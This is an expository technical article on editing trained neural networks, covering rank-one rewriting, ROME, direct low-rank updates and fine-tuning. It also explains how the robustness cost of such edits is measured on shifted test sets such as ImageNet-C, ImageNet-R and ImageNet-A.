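# Which layers to edit: how the updated layer and the editing method affect a model's robustness

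## What a model edit changes and how its robustness cost is measured

A model edit is a small change to the weights of a trained neural network, meant to correct one behaviour and leave the rest unchanged. An edit might get an image classifier to recognise cars on snow-covered roads, or get a language model to name a country's new prime minister. Editing takes much less computation than retraining a large network for every correction. But the network uses the same weights for every input, so a change made for snowy roads also applies to pictures of dogs. Developers usually check for damage by running the edited network on an ordinary test set, which can miss damage on inputs unlike the training data, such as blurred photographs or drawings. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, looked for this damage across several editing methods and layers, and found some in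 nearly every case.

### Layers and weights

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and puts out a score for each class on its list. Between the two stands a sequence of layers. In the simplest kind of network, layer *l* multiplies its input by a matrix of numbers W_l, the layer's weights, and then applies a fixed function σ to each entry of the result. A common choice of σ, called ReLU, sets negative entries to zero:

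f_l(x) = σ(W_l x)

The network chains L such layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Training sets the weights W, and an edit replaces them with weights W′ that differ in one or more layers. Editing a single layer leaves the computation in earlier layers unchanged but alters the input to every later layer. Two edits that change the same number of weights can therefore have quite different effects, depending on which layers they change.

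Real networks are more complicated than this formula. VGG16, an older image classifier used in many editing experiments, consists mostly of convolutions, which apply one small set of weights at every position in the image. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) treats a convolution and the normalisation step and ReLU that follow it as one layer, but changes only the convolution's weights. ResNets, another family of classifiers, have skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. A skip connection can weaken or cancel an edit made inside the block, so Santurkar and colleagues edit only the last layer of each block. The same layer number therefore means different things in different networks, and layer numbers from different studies are not comparable.

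### The editing tasks

Most of the image experiments start from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A classifier trained on it recognises vehicles on ordinary roads well but does worse when they are on snow. Santurkar and colleagues turned this weakness into an editing task. For training, they took one ImageNet photograph of a police van, marked the road by hand and replaced it with snow texture. The original picture x and the altered picture x′ specify the edit: the network should classify x′ as it classifies x. For testing, they searched the photo site Flickr for seven classes of object on snow, including fire trucks, school buses and motor scooters. They found about 20 usable photographs per class, but only nine of traffic lights. With about 130 test pictures in all, each one changes accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, so small differences between methods on this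 task mean little.

The same researchers automated the repainting to get more tasks without collecting more photographs. A segmentation model finds the pixels that belong to a concept, such as "road" or "mountain", and a style-transfer model gives those pixels a new texture, such as gravel or graffiti. Brown and colleagues combined 17 concepts with 8 styles to make 136 synthetic datasets. In one of their examples, a picture labeled "promontory" keeps its label while its mountain is restyled to look like autumn trees.

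The two groups use this pipeline differently. Santurkar's group trains on examples from one class and then tests whether the correction reaches other classes that contain the same concept. In the 136 datasets, every class in the validation set also occurs in the training set, which Brown's group acknowledges makes the task easier. Santurkar's group removed by hand the combinations in which the new texture hides the object that the classifier has to name, but Brown's group did not filter these out. Brown's group also took its training pictures from the ImageNet validation set and later tested on corrupted copies of that set. The overlap is small (0.215% of the validation set on average, 1.04% at most), and if anything it should make the edits look less harmful than they are.

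Another group of tasks concerns CLIP, an OpenAI model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with candidate captions, such as "an image of a dog" and "an image of a cat", and picking the best match, so it doesn't need a fixed list of classes. This works on many datasets without further training, but not on all. The original CLIP reached only 88% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where logistic regression on the raw pixels does better. Its performance could be close to random guessing when it had to judge the distance to the nearest car in a photograph.

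Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, picked out nine datasets on which a simple classifier trained on CLIP's internal features beat CLIP itself by more than ten percentage points. The robustness experiments use three of the nine:

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10 | 55,000 |
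| SVHN | house-number digits in street photographs | 10 | 68,257 |
| KITTI | distance to the nearest car | 4 | 6,347 |

Model edits range from correcting a classifier with one doctored photograph to adapting CLIP to tens of thousands of labelled digits. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would traditionally call the CLIP task fine-tuning or continual learning, but they include it because single-layer methods also apply to it. A finding about "edits" may come from either end of this range, so it is worth checking which.

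### Shifted test data

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. Data that differs from the training data in this way is called out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Three altered versions of ImageNet represent shifts that might occur when a classifier is deployed.

ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. They cover noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog) and digital artefacts such as heavy compression. The benchmark also has one extra corruption in each of these four categories. Brown and colleagues applied all 19 to their own editing data at all five severities, which gives 95 corrupted variants of each of the 136 validation sets, or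 12,920 in total.

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, embroideries, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The original ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photographs, so a classifier trained on it has seen few such images. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) found that a standard ResNet-50's error rate rose from 7.9% on ordinary photographs of those classes to 63.9% on the renditions. CLIP's training data came from the web, where drawings are common, so ImageNet-R probably differs less from CLIP's training data than from a VGG16's.

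ImageNet-A holds 7,500 unaltered photographs, again from 200 classes, chosen because classifiers fail on them. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded labelled pictures, removed every one that their ResNet-50 models classified correctly, and picked clear images by hand from the rest. They kept 80 of the 81,413 dragonfly pictures. People still classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly.

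This selection makes ImageNet-A scores very sensitive to ordinary accuracy among strong models. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet models and found that those weaker than a ResNet-50 score near chance on ImageNet-A. Among stronger models, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy corresponds to at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. If edited models follow the same slope, a strong classifier that loses one point on ImageNet could lose eight on ImageNet-A without losing more robustness than its lower ImageNet accuracy predicts.

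Robustness on one altered test set does not reliably predict robustness on another. Across the same models, robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly (r = 0.24) with robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of ordinary photographs collected to match the original. The ImageNet-R researchers dispute the broader inference that artificial corruptions are a poor guide to real shifts, because some training techniques built on artificial distortions did help with real renditions and real blur. Either way, a result on ImageNet-C alone is evidence of robustness to corruptions and only suggests how a model will handle other shifts.

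### Two penalties

An edited model can lose robustness in two places. Take the vehicles-on-snow edit, with blur as the shift. One can test the edited classifier on blurred pictures from all of ImageNet, many of them dogs, or on blurred pictures of vehicles on snow. Brown and colleagues define one measure for each:

original-task OOD penalty = Acc(edited model, shifted original data) − Acc(unedited model, shifted original data)

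editing-task OOD penalty = Acc(edited model, shifted editing data) − Acc(edited model, unshifted editing data)

Acc is accuracy, the share of correct answers. A negative penalty means a loss of accuracy, so −10 is worse than −2. The original-task penalty compares two models' accuracy on the same data, while the editing-task penalty compares one model's accuracy on two sets of data.

The following numbers are invented. Edit A works well on snow, and edit B hardly works at all.

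| Accuracy (%) | Unedited | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76 | 74 | 76 |
| Blurred ImageNet | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| Vehicles on snow | 50 | 80 | 52 |
| Blurred vehicles on snow | 35 | 60 | 37 |
| **Original-task OOD penalty** | | 46 − 50 = **−4** | 50 − 50 = **0** |
| **Editing-task OOD penalty** | | 60 − 80 = **−20** | 37 − 52 = **−15** |

Edit B does better than edit A on both penalties, but edit A is the better choice because it gets 60% of the blurred snow pictures right, while edit B gets only 37%.

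One problem with the editing-task penalty is that it ignores how much accuracy the unedited model loses. Blur makes any picture harder to classify, and in the example the unedited classifier already loses 15 points to it (from 50 to 35), so edit A's 20-point loss is only five points larger. Subtracting the unedited model's drop would fix this problem, but edit B would then score 0 against edit A's −5 and still look better, because it barely raises accuracy and so has little added accuracy to lose.

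The same problem arises well outside model editing. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the paths of road users, therefore scores each model separately on how little it degrades and how far it beats a naive baseline under the same shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that ResNet-50 did clearly better than AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, on their measure of total error under corruption. But when they measured how far each model fell from its own clean accuracy, robustness appeared to have declined from AlexNet to the ResNets.

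For edits, it makes sense to read the editing-task penalty alongside edit success, which is how often the edited model gives the intended new output. Santurkar and colleagues measure success relative to the unedited model. They take the pictures that the classifier got right before the repainting, count its mistakes on the repainted versions before and after the edit, and report the reduction as a share of the mistakes made before the edit. This share is negative when the edit causes more errors than it fixes.

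### Effective robustness

The original-task penalty has a different weakness because it doesn't separate a loss of robustness from a general decline in accuracy. Edit A lowered the invented classifier's accuracy by four points on blurred ImageNet, but also by two points on ordinary ImageNet. A classifier that has become slightly worse at everything will also do worse on blurred pictures, so the penalty of −4 may partly reflect that general decline.

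Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness to make the separation. They plotted accuracy on ordinary data against accuracy on shifted data for 78 standard ImageNet models, and found that on several shifts the points lay close to a line. The line gives a prediction β: a model with ordinary accuracy acc₁ should reach about β(acc₁) on the shifted data. Effective robustness is whatever the model achieves beyond that:

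ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₂ is the accuracy on shifted data. The accuracies fall along a straight line only after a change of scale. As *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) explains, one first converts each accuracy x to its logit, ln(x) − ln(1 − x), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and then fits the line to the logits.

In the invented example, suppose the line has slope 1 on the logit scale and passes through the unedited classifier's accuracies of 76% on ordinary pictures and 50% on blurred ones. It then predicts 47.3% blurred accuracy for a model with 74% ordinary accuracy. Edit A reached 46%, so its effective robustness is −1.3 points. The other 2.7 points of its 4-point penalty are expected of any model with 74% ordinary accuracy. An edit that left ordinary accuracy at 73% and blurred accuracy at 46% would have the same original-task penalty of −4 points, but its effective robustness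 would be almost zero.

The correction matters because ordinary accuracy explains much of a model's performance on out-of-distribution data after training. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies on six datasets and found that out-of-distribution performance closely tracked accuracy.

Effective robustness cannot replace the original-task penalty, because a change can raise ρ while lowering both accuracies. Taori and colleagues found this with small changes between video frames. Networks trained to resist deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than ResNet-50s without that training. Taori and colleagues therefore also recommend measuring relative robustness, the change in shifted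 accuracy that an intervention causes, which is the same quantity as the original-task OOD penalty.

Unedited CLIP already sits well above the line for ImageNet-trained models, as *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes. An edited CLIP can therefore lose much of its advantage and still have a positive ρ, so its ρ should be compared with that of CLIP before the edit rather than with zero. Fitting the line also requires models of varied accuracy. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), the ordinary accuracies of the blood-cell classifiers all lay between 98% and 99.7%, and the fitted line was nearly meaningless. Edited copies of a single network could easily have similarly close accuracies, so the line should be fitted to a wide pool of other models.

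### What language-model studies measure instead

Studies of edited language models usually report general capability, meaning performance on tasks unrelated to the edit, and rarely use either penalty. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), a typical example, makes a long series of edits and tests the model at intervals on five tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. One GLUE task is to judge whether a film review is positive or negative, and another is to judge whether one sentence follows from a second. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same list of tests, with identical questions before and after the edit. *MedKIT* (2026), which tests ways of adding medical knowledge to language models, reports the change as a percentage of the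 unedited model's score, so a fall from 60 to 57 would count as −5%, not −3 points.

Tests of general capability, like the original-task penalty, compare the edited model with the unedited one on material outside the edit. But they use standard questions in their standard form. A language model could keep its MMLU score after an edit and still do worse than before on the same questions with misspellings or unusual phrasing, and a general-capability test would not detect it. The term "out-of-domain" can be confusing here, because *MedKIT* uses it for degradation on subjects other than the edited one, not on shifted inputs.

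## Rewriting and other low-rank updates to one layer

Rewriting is meant to limit an edit's damage in advance, while general-capability tests and the original-task penalty show damage only afterward. The method makes a low-rank update to a single layer, using statistics of the layer's ordinary inputs to choose the update that disturbs those inputs least. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced it for image-generating networks in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, and Santurkar and colleagues then adapted it to classifiers.

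### A layer as a memory

Call the input of a weight matrix W a key k and the output a value v, so that v = Wk. The matrix then works like a lookup table holding many key-value pairs at once. If the keys all have length one and lie at right angles to one another, the table is easy to build:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying this matrix by k₁ gives exactly v₁, because the dot product of k₁ with every other key is zero. But at most n keys with n entries each can all be at right angles to one another. A trained layer handles far more inputs than that, so its keys overlap and the matrix can store most collections of pairs only approximately. If the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are the corresponding values, the W with the smallest total squared error satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

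In a convolution, a key is the list of channel values at one position in the picture. In Bau and colleagues' example, a layer has 512 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 × 3 kernels, so each key has 512 entries. Each value has 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304 entries, which describe what that position contributes to its neighbourhood in the output. In their generator of church pictures, one key tended to match similar things in many different pictures, so changing one stored value can change every dome the network generates.

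### Deriving the update

Suppose the layer should now give the value v* for the key k*. The new weights W′ have to do this exactly, while keeping the error on the stored pairs as small as possible:

minimise ‖V − W′K‖² subject to W′k* = v*

A Lagrange multiplier handles the constraint. It is a vector Λ with one entry for each entry of v*. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

The original weights satisfy WKKᵀ = VKᵀ, so WKKᵀ can replace VKᵀ on the right. Writing C for KKᵀ and multiplying both sides by its inverse gives the rewriting update:

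W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

C is the second-moment matrix of the keys. Its entry in row i and column j is the sum, over all stored keys, of entry i times entry j, so it records which channels tend to be active together. The update is one column vector times one row vector, which makes it rank one. The row C⁻¹k* determines which inputs the update responds to, and the column Λ determines what it adds to their outputs. The constraint fixes Λ:

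Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The row does not depend on v*. One can compute C once for a layer and reuse it for every later edit to that layer.

In practice, the values to preserve are the layer's current outputs, so V = WK. The objective is then to minimise ‖(W′ − W)K‖², the total squared change that the edit causes in the layer's outputs on the stored keys.

### Common keys and rare keys

A layer with two input channels is enough to show what this minimisation does. Say the stored keys are (1, 1), seen nine times, and (1, −1), seen once. Then

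C = [[10, 8], [8, 10]]

Let the new key be (1, 0). The obvious choice for the row is the new key itself, (1, 0). The derived row is C⁻¹(1, 0), which is proportional to (1, −0.8). Both act fully on the new key, since each has a product of 1 with it. Their products with the stored keys show how much of the intended change spills over:

| | Plain direction (1, 0) | Derived direction (1, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
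| New key (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Common key (1, 1), seen nine times | 1 | 0.2 |
| Rare key (1, −1), seen once | 1 | 1.8 |
| Weighted squared disturbance | 9 × 1² + 1² = 10 | 9 × 0.2² + 1.8² = 3.6 |

The derived direction cuts the total disturbance by almost two thirds because it barely changes the common key's output. But the rare key's output changes more than it does with the plain direction, and 1.8 times as much as the output the edit was meant to change.

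This affects robustness because C reflects only the inputs that someone chose to collect. Santurkar and colleagues computed it from the keys of the whole ordinary test set. A blurred photograph may produce much the same keys as a sharp one, and then the derivation protects it too. But where blur or a drawing style produces keys that are rare among ordinary photographs, the derivation leaves those inputs exposed, as it does (1, −1).

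### Real layers and several keys

The formula for Λ applies to a layer that only multiplies by a matrix, without the normalisation and ReLU that usually follow. Bau and colleagues therefore keep the derived row but use gradient descent to find a Λ that brings the whole layer's output for k* close to v*.

An edit also usually involves many keys, since a snowy road covers many positions in a picture. Santurkar and colleagues condense these keys into one vector d, their top eigenvector, which is the single direction that best accounts for them. The update becomes

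W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

and with a single key, d is simply k* up to scale. Bau and colleagues also allow several directions at once. They used a rank-ten update to turn church domes into spires and a rank-three update to remove glasses from faces.

In Bau and colleagues' interface, a user pastes a hat onto one generated horse and marks a few other horses' heads, and about eight seconds later the network draws hats on horses in general. They compared this restricted update with training the same layer freely and with training all the weights. One task was to make a face generator produce more smiles, and they measured unwanted change as the perceptual difference outside the mouth before and after the edit. This difference was 0.04 with the restriction, 0.30 with free training of the layer and 0.40 with training of all weights. Free training of the layer did produce more smiles (90.9% of faces,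 against 84.4% with the restriction and 78.4% before any edit). On the dome-to-spire edit, the restricted update caused less unwanted change and also changed more of the dome pixels (92%, against 81% for free training of the layer and 41% for training of all weights).

The restriction both lowers the rank of the update and sets its direction, and free training removes both constraints, so these comparisons don't show that the derived direction caused the improvement. The optimisation procedure also mattered. In their main method, Bau and colleagues train the whole layer and repeatedly project the change back onto the allowed directions. When they instead trained Λ directly under the same restriction, the unwanted change in the smile task rose from 0.04 to 0.14.

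### Keys and values from a pair of pictures

For a generator, the user supplies the new value by pasting something into a picture. A classifier has no picture to paste into, so Santurkar and colleagues take the key and the value from two versions of one photograph. Suppose a classifier fails on cars with wooden wheels. The original x shows a car with ordinary wheels, and the altered x′ shows the same car with wooden ones. The steps are:

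1. Run x′ through the network up to the input of the chosen layer. The vectors at the wheel's positions are the keys.
2. Run x through the network and through the chosen layer. The output vectors at the same positions are the values.
3. Train Λ so that the edited layer gives those values for those keys.

If this works, the later layers receive much the same signal for a wooden wheel as for an ordinary one, and that should hold for trucks and scooters as well as cars. The procedure doesn't use class labels. When there are several pairs of pictures, it pools the positions from all of them.

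A mask marks which positions belong to the wheel. Santurkar and colleagues found that rewriting worked better when they dropped the mask and matched keys to values across the whole image. They guess that the unchanged background limits the change to the layer, since the layer has to keep giving its old outputs there. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) criticises existing editing methods for often relying on object masks and changing representations one image at a time. The criticism about masks applies only partly to rewriting, because the update itself needs no mask but someone still has to mark the concept to produce x′.

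### Rewriting against fine-tuning

Santurkar and colleagues compared rewriting with two kinds of fine-tuning on the same examples. Local fine-tuning trained only the chosen layer, and global fine-tuning trained that layer and every later one.

The vehicles-on-snow experiment used a single exemplar, a police van on a road repainted as snow, to edit the last convolutional layer of a VGG16. Rewriting lowered the error rate on real snow photographs for several vehicle classes, although the edit had used only one. Neither kind of fine-tuning improved accuracy. The test set was too small to set any pictures aside for tuning, so the training settings came from the paper's larger synthetic experiments.

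An edit that makes the network treat snow as road could harm classes for which snow is a useful clue, such as skis. Of the 50,000 ImageNet test pictures, 246 contain snow, and accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three pictures. This is reassuring for ordinary snow scenes, but the pictures are sharp photographs from the original test set, so the result doesn't show how the edit affects blurred ones.

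A second task concerned a known weakness of CLIP, which classifies a teapot or a mug as an iPod when a handwritten "iPod" label is stuck on it. Santurkar and colleagues rewrote one layer of a CLIP model, again using one exemplar, so that the written word mapped to a blank patch. This corrected every such error in their tests on six kinds of household object. Local fine-tuning corrected only some of them. Global fine-tuning corrected most, but the model then tended to associate the word "iPod" with "teapot", the class used for training, and it got worse at recognising real iPods.

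The synthetic experiments covered many more concepts and styles, and used VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on ImageNet or on Places365, a collection of scenes. Each edit used three or ten exemplars from one class. For every combination of concept and style, the researchers picked the layer and training settings that worked best on a validation set. They excluded any setting that reduced ordinary test accuracy by more than 0.25%, and if none qualified, they left the model unedited.

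Rewriting and fine-tuning both corrected many errors on the class used for training. On other classes containing the same concept, rewriting with only three exemplars still cut errors, often by more than 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning usually caused more errors than it fixed. Fine-tuning with more exemplars, or allowing a larger loss of ordinary accuracy, didn't help and often made the results on those classes worse.

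This is good evidence that rewriting carries a correction from one class to another, but weaker evidence about why. The fine-tuning baselines learned from the altered picture and its label, and every label within a task was the same. A network can do well on such training by predicting that label more often, which would explain both the teapot problem and the new errors in other classes. Rewriting instead used the layer's output for the unaltered picture as its target, so the comparison changes both the training objective and the form of the update.

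In a more informative ablation, Santurkar and colleagues kept the rewriting objective but dropped the rank-one restriction. The edit then corrected far fewer errors, both on the training class and on the others. They concluded that the restriction keeps the layer from overfitting to a handful of exemplars. So low rank does seem to matter, at least when training data is this scarce.

### ROME: the same update in a language model

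Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the formula to edit facts in GPT-style language models, in a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Each layer of these models contains a two-step network, the MLP, which processes each token (a word or part of a word) separately. Its first matrix and a nonlinearity produce a vector of activations, and its second matrix turns this vector into the MLP's output. ROME treats the second matrix as the memory and edits it in one middle layer.

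Suppose an edit is meant to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. The key is the vector of activations at the last token of "Space Needle". The words before the name affect this vector, so Meng and colleagues average it over 50 random openings of two to ten tokens. They use gradient descent to find the value, an output vector that makes the model complete a sentence about the tower's location with "Paris". A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes it as a tower. Nothing nonlinear follows the second matrix inside the MLP, so the exact formula for Λ applies. C comes from the activations on Wikipedia text, and *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) gives the sample size as 100,000.

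Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false facts that the model initially considered unlikely. For GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they report:

| Method | Edit success (%) | Success on paraphrases (%) | Similar subjects still correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
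| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

An edit succeeds here if it makes the new answer more probable than the true one. The last column covers similar subjects, for which the old answer is true and should not change. Fine-tuning either changed the answers for these subjects too or, with the limit, failed on paraphrases, while ROME did well on both. This side effect was worse on the larger GPT-J, where fine-tuning left only 10.3% of similar subjects correct, compared with 78.9% for ROME and 83.0% before the edit.

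These results depended heavily on the choice of test. On an older benchmark that checked unrelated facts picked at random, all the methods scored about the same as the unedited model. Fifteen volunteers who compared the methods found ROME's text more often consistent with the new fact than text from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. The automatic measures had not shown this difference in fluency.

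ROME changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. After an edit to the Space Needle's location, a model may still give the old answer when asked for Seattle's landmark. Later methods extended ROME's approach to thousands of facts. MEMIT spreads the update over several layers and uses C to penalize disturbance. AlphaEdit goes further and confines the update to directions that hardly occur in the text used to compute C.

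### What goes into C

If C protects common keys at the expense of rare ones, an editor that computes C from Wikipedia should protect the model's handling of encyclopedic prose but not its other abilities. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in current language models. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits with the usual Wikipedia C, Qwen3-8B scored 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a C computed from text the model had generated itself, it scored 79.9% after the same number of edits.

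Their explanation is that Wikipedia contains little mathematics or code, so C contains little information about the directions those tasks use. A smaller experiment on OLMo-2 supports this more directly. The model's training data is public, so Kwon and colleagues could compute C from the actual pretraining mixture. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, using that mixture instead of Wikipedia raised the GSM8K score from 35.2% to 48.5% and a coding score from 14.0% to 23.8%, but modestly reduced the quality of the edits. The editing method was the same in both cases, so the difference in damage comes from the text used to compute C. These runs involve thousands of edits, so they provide little evidence about the harm from a single edit.

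Another objection is that C⁻¹ makes edits fragile. In the worked example, if a rephrased question changes the new key from (1, 0) to (1, −0.2), the plain direction still applies exactly the intended change, but the derived direction applies 1.16 times as much. This happens because C⁻¹ magnifies small differences along directions that the stored keys rarely use. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when editing several facts about one subject. Rephrasing a statement as a question or an instruction changed the key only slightly (cosine similarity 0.88 to 0.92), but it shifted the update's output by 26.1 on average, more than the shift of about 23.3 that the edited facts could tolerate. Replacing C with the identity matrix, which gives the plain direction, reduced the shift to 17.4.

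The tolerance was tight because several facts were fitted into one value. With a single fact per subject, it was about 92.9, so a shift of 26 would do little harm. Liu and colleagues also argue that C is unnecessary because the keys of different subjects are nearly at right angles (cosine similarity 0.04). If so, the plain direction hardly disturbs other subjects. But they measured similarity between named subjects, whereas the damage in Kwon and colleagues' experiments was to mathematics and code.

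### Keys outside the stored span

A rare key at least has some weight in C. The extreme case is a new key that partly points where no stored key does. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, prove what happens to the update then. The span of K is the set of all vectors that one can build by scaling and adding the stored keys. Any new key splits into a part inside the span and a residual r at right angles to it:

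k* = k̂ + r

If the stored keys don't fill the whole space, C has no inverse, and the usual remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity, λI. Since Cr = 0, the residual's contribution to the update direction is

(C + λI)⁻¹r = r/λ

It lies entirely outside the span, and the smaller λ is, the more it dominates the direction.

Yang and colleagues conclude that this residual disrupts the associations already stored, but their proof doesn't support that conclusion. The residual is at right angles to every stored key, so its product with each of them is zero and it doesn't change their outputs. It does change the output for inputs missing from K. Removing the rare key (1, −1) from the worked example leaves only (1, 1) stored. With λ close to zero, the direction then approaches (1, −1), which disturbs the stored key by 0 and the removed key by 2, compared with 1.8 before. The limitation is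 real, but it concerns unfamiliar inputs, so a test on ordinary data could easily miss it.

The residual vanishes when k* lies in the span. Yang and colleagues meet this condition because they use rewriting to repair models that have already trained on the corrupted pictures that cause the fault, so the keys of those pictures can go into K. The strict condition probably holds fairly often in ordinary use too. A layer with 512 input channels needs only 512 independent keys to fill the space, and three pictures with 14 × 14 positions each supply 588 keys in total. C is computed from thousands of pictures, so a direction is more likely to be rare than absent, unless some channels are never active.

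Rewriting did well in the repair setting. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) with a backdoor that made it misclassify nearly any picture carrying a faint logo. Rewriting the last convolutional layer with one cleaned picture cut the attack's success rate from 99.94% to 2.57%, while overall accuracy fell from 93.67% to 92.93%. Fine-tuning that layer on one picture left the attack's success rate at 73.07% and overall accuracy at 90.83%. They got better results by choosing the layer separately for each fault.

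### Direct low-rank editing

Rewriting combines a low-rank update with a derived direction. Brown and colleagues wanted to know how much of its success comes from low rank alone, so they built a method without the derivation. Direct low-rank editing replaces the weights W of one layer with

W + UVᵀ

where U and V have r columns each and r, chosen in advance, is the highest rank the update can have. Gradient descent trains both factors while everything else stays frozen. LoRA uses the same form, typically in many layers at once. The objective is output collision, meaning that the layer's outputs for x and x′ should match. As Brown and colleagues write it, both pictures pass through the edited layer, so the target itself can move during training. In rewriting the target is the original layer's output, which stays put.

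The method needs no C, which saves computing and inverting a matrix that may have 4,096 rows and columns. Brown and colleagues note that a careful implementation of rewriting can also avoid the inversion, and they didn't time the two methods. More importantly, without C, the training gives V no information about the original data. Each gradient step changes V only along keys from the editing pictures. In the worked example, if the new key were the only training input and the target were fixed, V would move along (1, 0), the plain direction that disturbs the common key fully.

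For convolutions, Brown and colleagues give the update the form of a 1 × 1 convolution, which multiplies the channel values at every position by the same low-rank matrix:

output = conv(x, W) + conv(x, UVᵀ)

The 1 × 1 update is equivalent to changing only the centre weight of each 3 × 3 kernel. The layer with 512 input and 256 output channels has 1,179,648 weights, and a rank-one update of this kind trains 256 + 512 = 768 numbers. They also used the 1 × 1 form for their version of rewriting, where V is given and only the 256 entries of U need training. The rewriting of Bau and colleagues is less restricted, since its Λ has 2,304 entries and can change all nine weights of each kernel.

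Brown and colleagues conclude that much of rewriting's effectiveness comes from the rank restriction alone, although direct low-rank editing was less robust than rewriting when they corrupted the editing images. The ablation by Santurkar and colleagues also supports the conclusion about rank. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, results for both methods varied noticeably with the random starting values, so they ran each method about ten times and kept the edit with the best validation accuracy. This makes it hard to tell how much rewriting's derivation adds.

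The other is an error that Brown and colleagues report in their own rewriting code, which subtracted the average key from every key before computing C. The derivation doesn't call for this. In the worked example it would remove the whole benefit. The average key is (1, 0.8), so after subtraction the first entry of every key is zero, and with a small λI added to make C invertible, the derived direction becomes (1, 0), the plain one. Real keys vary in every active channel, so the effect there should be milder. Brown and colleagues expected it to be small because nearby normalisation layers keep the averages down. But in a VGG16, a ReLU comes between the normalisation and the next convolution. Its outputs are never negative, so every channel that is ever active has an average above zero. They were still assessing the effect when they published, and until someone measures it, their rewriting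 results are for a variant of the method.

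## Fine-tuning one layer, several layers or the whole model

Fine-tuning changes weights by ordinary gradient training, without deriving a direction for the update or limiting its rank. An editor must choose which layers to train and what to train them toward. Brown and colleagues use five versions of fine-tuning that differ in both choices.

### Layers and objectives

Two of the versions use output collision, the objective of direct low-rank editing. Write f≤l(x) for the output of the first *l* layers and n_l for the number of values in it. Training then minimises the mean squared difference between the outputs for the original picture x and the altered picture x′:

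loss = ‖f≤l(x) − f≤l(x′)‖² / n_l

When the loss is zero, the network must assign both pictures the same class. The other three versions train on labels by comparing the whole network's prediction for a picture with the picture's correct class y. The last column of the table uses as an example layer 10 of VGG16, which has 16 layers with weights.

| Version | Layers trained | Objective | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
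| Local fine-tuning for output collision | *l* | match outputs at layer *l* | 10 |
| Global fine-tuning for output collision | 1 to *l* | match outputs at layer *l* | 1–10 |
| Local fine-tuning on labels | *l* | predict y | 10 |
| Global fine-tuning on labels | *l* to the last | predict y | 10–16 |
| Full fine-tuning | all | predict y | 1–16 |

Which layers "global" fine-tuning trains depends on the loss. The output-collision loss depends only on layers up to *l*, so global fine-tuning with that loss trains layers 1 to *l*. Global fine-tuning on labels trains layer *l* and all later layers, as in Santurkar and colleagues' baselines. With *l* = 1, the collision version trains a single layer and the label version trains the whole network. With *l* = 16, the reverse is true.

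Comparing versions from different halves of the table can also confound the effect of the layers with that of the objective. If local fine-tuning for output collision preserves more robustness than global fine-tuning on labels, the reason could be the smaller number of layers or the different objective. Comparing local and global fine-tuning on the same objective avoids this problem, but not every task allows both objectives. The snow task supplies pairs of pictures as well as labels, but a handwritten digit from MNIST has no "original" to match, so edits of CLIP on that task have to use labels.

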